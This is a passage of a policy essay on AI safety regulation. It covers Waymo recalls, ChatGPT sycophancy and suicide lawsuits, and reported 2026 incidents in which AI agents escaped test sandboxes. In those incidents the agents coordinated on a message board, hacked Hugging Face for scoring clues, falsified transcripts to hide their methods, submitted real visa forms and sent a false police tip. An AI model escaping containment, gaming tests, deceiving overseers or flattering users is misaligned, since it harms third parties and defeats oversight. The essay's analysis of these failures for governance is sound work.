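On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had changed how its cars handled closures. But on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

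Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to NHTSA's letter of acknowledgement (2026), Waymo notified the agency of a recall on 12 June. It began returning to freeways on 25 June. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that one passenger had expected to die, and that Waymo offered three free rides.

Waymo recorded at least eight more cases of its cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The company updated the software on 6 November, but a few days later three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

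On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covered both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, although the order applied only in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A spokesperson said the incidents near the Highway 101 site had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

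Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and one recall still had no fix by the end of the month, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

After the June recall, Waymo largely judged for itself when its cars were ready to return to freeways. The November permit restriction, by contrast, stays in place until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). This is much closer to how the FDA treats a new drug, but the burden of proof moved to Waymo only after repeated failures.

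The table counts days from the first known case of each failure:

| Failure and first known case | Detection | Report to a regulator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging, 2 October 2023 | Cruise knew within a day | Day 1, without the dragging; California had the full video on day 11 | Permits suspended on day 22; recall on day 36 |
| Waymo and school buses, 22 September 2025 | NHTSA knew by day 25, from the media | Recall filed on day 79 | All cars updated by day 56, but violations continued |
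| Waymo and closed freeway lanes, 11 April 2026 | Waymo was reviewing it by day 9 | Recall reported on day 62 | All cars updated by day 79, but the problem returned; California freeway ban on day 214 |

In both Waymo cases, the company or an outsider noticed the problem within a month, but establishing that the first fix had not worked took far longer.

### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo's overall safety record is good. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The result depends partly on the choice of comparison drivers, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A regulator that kept the cars off city streets because of the incidents above could easily cause more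 injuries than it prevented.

A low average crash rate can hide a new fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and driverless cars have 0.72, which is 82 percent fewer. A software update then introduces a fault that causes one extra injury crash every 10 million miles. The driverless rate rises to 0.82, which is still 79.5 percent below the human rate, but over 270 million miles the fault would cause 27 avoidable injury crashes.

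The total also combines many versions of the software. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in 2025, so the cars drove roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks between mid-September, when most of them had the faulty update, and the end of the repair in mid-November. The fault caused no collisions in that time, so crash data alone would not have revealed it. The 100 million miles that Waymo had driven by July were no evidence about an update released in August.

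Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be involved in only about three over 270 million miles. By the rule of three, a kind of accident that has never happened in that distance could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. At Waymo's 2025 pace, that would be a little more than once a year.

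### Problems with the crash data

The standing order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles their cars have driven, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for companies that publish their mileage, as Waymo does. Reports of drug side effects have a similar gap, since they don't show how many people took the drug.

Reporting is also uneven, because some companies learn of more crashes than others. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and constantly receives data from them. A carmaker that has sold a million cars with driver-assistance software may never hear about a crash unless the owner complains or the car transmits a record of it. A company that monitors its cars closely can therefore look worse because it has more crashes to report. Totals can be too high as well as too low, because several companies may report the same crash with different details, as NHTSA warns on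 its crash data page.

The order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA has reasons to protect trade secrets, but these are the details an outside researcher would want when looking for a new kind of failure. A shared software version, for example, is often the best clue that two odd crashes have the same cause.

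NHTSA could improve the data fairly cheaply by requiring companies to report monthly mileage for each software version. It could also require reports of a few events that involve no collision, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed road. That would have brought in the Waymo cases sooner, but regulators know to list these events only because those cases have already come to light. A broader duty to report any sudden rise in traffic violations would be more likely to catch the next unlisted hazard. Waymo's engineers were already tracking such a rise in October 2025.

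### What a general-purpose model lacks

Three features make this system stronger than most AI regulation. The first is that the cars' use can be measured in miles. A mile is a crude unit, since a mile of empty desert road is safer than a mile past a school, but it allows a comparison with human drivers. A developer of a general-purpose model can count conversations, but one may be a request for a recipe and another may give an agent access to a company's servers. There is also rarely a record of how often people cause harm when doing the same task.

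The open-ended defect standard matters more. No American statute requires the developer of a general-purpose model to recall it for posing an unreasonable risk. The FTC's ban on unfair practices comes closest, but it protects only consumers, and its enforcement depends heavily on who the commissioners are. Even if Congress copied the motor vehicle standard, it would be harder to apply to these models. Traffic law already forbids passing a stopped school bus, so nobody had to argue over whether doing so was a fault. The defect standard can stay vague partly because the traffic code is so detailed. No equivalent code covers most of what a general-purpose model does, and its developer can often say that the user asked for a strange answer.

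A developer that runs a general-purpose model on its own servers can make something like an over-the-air fix, changing the model for every user in a day, faster than Waymo updated its fleet. It cannot do this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone may have kept a copy. Quick updates can also introduce new faults. An update caused the school bus problem, and changing a language model to stop one kind of answer can alter its behaviour on unrelated tasks that nobody thinks to retest.

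Driverless cars also fail in public. Bus cameras, a television station and other motorists recorded Waymo's mistakes, so regulators had independent evidence to compare with the company's account. In most chatbot conversations, the user is the only witness and may not realise that anything has gone wrong, and the company usually holds the only full set of records.

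## Chatbots that flatter or harm users: company monitoring and product liability

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users. It praised bad ideas, fed people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this sycophancy and had been measuring it since at least 2022, but no law listed it as a hazard and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company later published two unusually frank accounts of how the fault got past its checks.

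### How the April update got through

Developers train a chatbot partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model so high-scoring answers become more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with memory changes and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

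A small change in how training signals are weighted can make a chatbot flatter users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the frank answer. If user ratings make up 40 percent of the score, the frank answer gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, so training favours flattery even though nobody intended it.

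OpenAI's automated tests of the finished update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the trial results despite the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

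The trial was a poor check for this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which had probably helped to cause the problem. A model that has learned to please users will score well on that feedback. The testers' judgement was more independent but vague. Neither account includes how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, so it is hard to say how much weight OpenAI should have given their judgement.

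The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

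The episode lasted about five days, and no regulator ordered the rollback. Waymo, by comparison, took 56 days to update its cars after the first school bus case. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and nobody has published an estimate of how many of them the update harmed.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also conceded that its tests would never catch every problem and that some would first appear in real-world use.

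### What OpenAI has measured in long conversations

Flattery is easy to notice in a single reply, but someone who has spent weeks discussing a persecution fantasy with a chatbot may notice nothing wrong and may well give its replies a thumbs-up. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people might be having such conversations. Staff wrote detailed descriptions of the warning signs, had outside experts review them, and looked for matches in ordinary use.

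| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, if there are 700 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,050,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,050,000 |

The last column uses OpenAI's user count for August 2025, which plaintiffs' lawyers quote in a petition filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of messages includes both explicit and implicit signs, but the share of users counts only explicit ones.

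OpenAI warns that small differences in method could change these estimates a lot. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 users are planning suicide and the software detects 8 of them. If it also wrongly flags 7 of the other 9,990, it will report 15 in 10,000, or 0.15 percent, and almost half of those will be false alarms.

The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. To find out whether the chatbot makes more people suicidal, researchers would have to compare similar people who use chatbots heavily, lightly or not at all.

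OpenAI has better evidence about how its models respond. Its automated graders found that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92 percent of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the test around cases its existing models were getting wrong, so the 27 percent is weak evidence of how the previous version performed in ordinary use. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found that it gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers. They agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, which suggests that experts often disagree about what a good answer is.

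Six months after the April update, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for future models.

### What the families allege

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew to his bedroom and gave up basketball. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounts in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

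Drug regulators rely on doctors' reports. The therapist's mistake shows a weakness in that approach, because a report from this therapist would have named the wrong product.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from some of their lawyers, says that ChatGPT validated, encouraged and assisted his plans. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it also alleges that the company could block conversations automatically, and did so when users sought copyrighted material, but chose not to do so for self-harm. If these allegations are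 true, the company's monitoring detected the danger and nobody acted on it.

OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safety measures.

Seven more lawsuits followed that month, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". If such warnings existed, they came well before the April update, because GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations are true.

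### Defect, negligence and causation

The families can sue under two older kinds of claim, neither of which requires a statute that names sycophancy or chatbot dependence. In a negligence claim, the family must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. In a strict liability claim, the family must prove that the product was defective, and the company can lose even if it was careful. In both, the family must also prove that the carelessness or defect caused the harm.

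California courts have two tests for a defective design. A design fails the first if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines rely on the first test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A failure-to-warn claim is narrower because the maker is liable only for risks it knew about or that the best science of the time could have revealed.

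In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling concerns only whether the law could make the companies liable.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected product liability claims over violent video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. The judge separated the app's design from what its characters said, and treated the app as a product for claims about the missing age checks, the characters' programmed human mannerisms and the lack of a filter for indecent content, which were all design choices. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it results from training choices, which resemble design choices, but users encounter it only as words.

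**Negligence.** The judge found that the companies had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk, so they had a duty to reduce it. Garcia alleged that Google, citing its safety policies, had refused to release an earlier chatbot built by the same engineers, and that Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Those concerns did not have to mention suicide, because a generalised risk was enough. Negligence can therefore cover an unlisted hazard if someone has foreseen roughly that kind of harm.

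To allege causation in the claim about missing warnings, Garcia only had to say that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Proving it at trial would have been much harder. Suicide usually has several causes, and a jury would have had to decide whether Sewell would have lived without the app, with no good statistics on how often such apps contribute to a death.

The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words as speech. The judge was "not prepared" to agree at that stage, and a higher court could disagree with her. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope, but also raises the opposite possibility, that such lawsuits extinguish the AI industry. That outcome looks far-fetched so far.

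### Settlement in one case, a long wait in the other

No higher court will review the ruling unless the case reopens. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or return with good cause (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The companies also agreed "in principle" to settle with several other families (Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026)). Character.AI had already stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, about 21 months after Sewell's death.

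Plaintiffs can question a company's staff under oath and force it to hand over internal documents, which journalists and doctors cannot do. A settlement pays the family sooner, but it usually keeps this evidence private. Kaminski hopes that authorities will learn about new harms from lawsuits, but that depends heavily on some of the evidence becoming public.

The Raine case is still undecided. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with 11 others against OpenAI and paused all 12 until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it. By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years (Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from 1 December 2026, describes families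 still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

Some cases involve people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and separate lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to each death. In April a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit over Soelberg's suicide while the state suit over Adams's death continued, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won’t be halted* (2026). Product liability can cover a bystander like Adams, who would be hard to describe as a consumer under the FTC Act.

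The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 mostly make a different argument, that the company misled the public by calling its products safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts nine state courts that will now consider similar claims in parallel, including one in Florida, which sued in June. The states' complaints range from suicide to bad tax advice and rogue agents. This range shows how much an open-ended duty can cover and how hard it will be for OpenAI to learn from the outcomes what it should have done.

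### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive settles some of what the Florida judge had to work out from old cases. It defines software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. According to its preamble, however, information is not a product, so lawyers will probably still argue over whether a chatbot's design or its words caused the harm.

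People can claim for death, physical injury, "medically recognised" psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. A user who becomes depressed could therefore have a claim, but one who only becomes lonelier would not. The claimant must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, as in America. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

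Under the old 1985 rules, a maker could generally escape liability by showing that the defect probably appeared after the product left its hands. The directive also removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. A company in OpenAI's position could not defend a sycophantic update by showing that the model was fine when it launched a year earlier.

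### Who pays for a hazard that nobody could have discovered

A company can still escape liability under the development-risk defence by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. A company therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance or on the usual practice in its industry.

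Suppose a company launches a companion app in 2027 and signs up 20 million subscribers. By 2029, a hundred of them have developed a severe sleep disorder that no doctor had seen before, and each has lost €200,000 in earnings and medical costs. In 2030 researchers invent a new kind of brain scan and use it to trace the disorder to the app's synthetic voice.

If the defence is available, the company can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have found the defect before 2030. The 100 people then bear the loss, except for what insurance or the state covers. Without the defence, the company owes €20 million, or €1 per subscriber. The defence should fail for new cases after 2030, because the company still controls the app and the defect is discoverable by then. The directive is less clear about whether the discovery also helps the first 100, and no court has interpreted its wording yet.

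The defence would not have protected OpenAI over the April update, since researchers had already published work on sycophancy and the company's own guidelines for its models discouraged it. The defence is harder to apply when the general risk is known but nobody can detect the particular fault. Courts have disagreed about this in cases involving infected blood. In 1999 a Dutch court excused a blood bank that had supplied blood with HIV, because no test could have detected such a recent infection. In 2001 the English High Court refused to excuse suppliers of blood with hepatitis C, even though they had no way to screen for it, because the risk was known.

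A developer who knows that its models sometimes go wrong in unpredictable ways might have no defence under the English approach when they do so again, but would often have one under the Dutch approach. As with OSHA's "recognised" hazards, the outcome depends largely on how broadly the court describes the danger.

Supporters of the defence argue that liability is meant to encourage precautions, and nobody can take precautions against a danger that can't be discovered. Insurers struggle to price such a risk, so they may charge high premiums or refuse cover, and some useful products may never reach the market. A small company held liable might go bankrupt, leaving its victims uncompensated anyway.

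Opponents reply that someone has to bear the loss, and that a company with millions of customers, which also earned money from the product, can spread it far more easily than one injured person. They add that companies can respond even to unknown hazards, by releasing a product to fewer people at first or paying for research into its effects. This last argument is especially strong for chatbots, because what outside scientists can discover depends largely on which records the developer shares. A developer that shares nothing might later benefit from the ignorance it helped create, although a court could find that ordinary statistics would have revealed the defect.

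The case against the defence seems stronger for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, since the cost per user would usually be small, and weaker for a start-up. There is little experience to settle the matter. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products under the 1985 rules, and companies kept selling there, but both are small markets, and makers design these goods for the whole of Europe. The new directive lets countries keep such exclusions, and add new ones for particular types of product if they can justify them.

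### How the harm got onto a list

New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots while the lawsuits were still under way. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025, 20 months after Sewell Setzer's death. It applies to systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users at least every three hours in a long conversation that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

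California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires chatbot operators to have a suicide protocol and publish it. Its protections for users the operator knows are minors include measures against sexually explicit images and a reminder every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or for $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. They don't have to report how many users they have, so the state won't be able to calculate a referral rate.

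Like other laws that list specific hazards, these two give companies clear notice and are easy to enforce, but they concentrate on suicide and self-harm, the subjects of the best-known lawsuits. As enacted, neither requires a protocol for delusions or mania, though OpenAI's estimates suggest that hundreds of thousands of its users may show signs of them each week. Neither mentions sycophancy, so an operator could comply with both and still release a sycophantic update like OpenAI's in April 2025.

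## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the incident-reporting laws

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. California and the European Union already had laws requiring frontier developers to report certain incidents, but those laws did little to reveal these events. The public heard about them from the companies, their victims, independent researchers and government testers, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

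### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the tests without many of the safeguards on its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI relied instead on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other.

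The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them. They found flaws in a service that supplied them with software, and they used that service to reach the internet and as a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part.

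OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, study what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. People had previously thought that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

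The attack was also pointless, because the agents already knew how to produce the answers to their tasks and OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got them. They had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check their methods, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring.

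### Seven weeks of warnings

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym and the message board. They advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the software service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way out. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

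Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI exchanged information with Hugging Face, found that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI's monitoring had therefore detected the problem, but the news did not reach anyone who understood it and could stop the tests. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and its staff had not acted on an alert two weeks before the breach.

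A regulator would particularly want to know why the run continued after 27 June. Wijk and colleagues could not answer this because their remit covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days at the company over three visits, partly because the data they first received was incomplete. They had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Despite these limits, they corrected the public account of the attack's size within six weeks, which suggests that outside investigators are worth having.

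### Incidents that came out later

Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers found similar incidents once they looked. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain agents by 24 August. The UK institute is a government body that tests other organisations' models, so a reporting law for developers would not normally cover it.

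Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, as Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Two more incidents involved OpenAI. In May its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed this only in September.

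The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October involved no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Another model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide.

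| Incident | How it came out | Delay | Duty to report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Became public some time after the Hugging Face attack | At least seven weeks | Unclear in the EU, and OpenAI did not report it there |
| Visa forms, May and August | Anthropic told the government | Public in October | Probably none |
| Australian portal, June | OpenAI told the government | About three months | None specific to AI in Australia; unclear in the EU |
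| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face announced it, then OpenAI traced it to its agents | Three days after the intrusion ended, then four more | No in California; probably yes in the EU |
| False police tip, July | Anthropic found it and told the police | About two months | Probably none |

Hugging Face's announcement came much faster than the others, probably because the company was defending its own servers. The police had no reason to think that an AI model had sent the tip, and only Anthropic had the records that could show that one had.

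### California's four categories

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds, which LawAI reviews in its recommended amendments to the law:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and a death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about, with mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.
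3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't fit the first three categories. "Loss of control" describes the event well, but the law makes a loss of control reportable only after someone is hurt.

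The fourth category, which covers deception, is harder to rule out. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found small passages that agents had falsified to hide how they had worked. The law excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. The deception must also have shown a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which suggests that it did, but as LawAI points out, no developer can apply the law's wording on this condition with confidence. State officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

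It was also unclear whether SB 53 covered the internal research model, because public data does not show whether the model's training passed the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As training becomes more efficient, smaller models will be able to do the same things.

The state learns little even when an incident is reportable. The developer must state when the incident happened, why it qualifies and whether the model was in internal use, and give a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not authorise the emergency office to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Large developers also send summaries of their assessments of internal use, but these fill only part of the gap because a developer that assesses less has less to report.

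State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024. That bill would have made some autonomous behaviour reportable before anyone was hurt, but only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI and the state could therefore have had much the same argument.

### The EU's borrowed definition

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. As Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, explain, legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and never adapted it when they added rules for models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

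- death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. Read literally, the law therefore probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. But the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public database that imposes no legal duties, labels the attack an AI incident because it compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure.

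The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration". Bastians and Herbosch argue that this wording also covers a model that attacks someone else, because a model that exfiltrates itself is carrying out the breach. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, has a similar clause. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission alone enforces these rules and says it will follow its own reading.

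The internal model raised a separate problem, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. But GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available before agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and even an indirect role in an incident triggers the reporting duty. Sol's involvement therefore brought the incident within the Act, and a useful report would have to describe the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a respectable argument for not reporting the incident.

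OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face but did not report RubyGems, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, which is plausible but hard to check from outside. They want the Commission to state that attacks by a model count and to clarify whether near misses do. The Act also lets EU regulators share reports with their American counterparts, who could in principle learn this way about an incident at a company in San Francisco.

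### New York, Illinois and the reporting clock

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the consultancy KPMG. The Illinois law takes effect the same day and closely follows the New York and California laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A repeat of the Hugging Face attack would therefore probably fall outside the New York and Illinois laws too, unless officials interpreted the deception category more broadly.

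The laws differ more in their deadlines than in their definitions. In California, a developer generally has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Illinois allows 72 hours from the time a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

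Suppose the California and Illinois laws had both been in force and had covered any agent that got around its developer's controls, and that OpenAI had counted the deadlines from the alert of 27 June. California's deadline would have been 12 July, a day after agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The Illinois deadline would have been 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. An official would still have had to recognize why a message board mattered, which OpenAI's own leaders had not done, and SB 53 would have given that official no power to stop the tests.

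A short reporting deadline also doesn't make developers detect incidents sooner. Anthropic told Philadelphia's police about the false tip within a couple of weeks of finding it, but took about two months to find it. If the deadline runs from when a developer learns of an incident, developers that monitor their agents less get more time. To address this, LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

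### Proposals for a wider trigger

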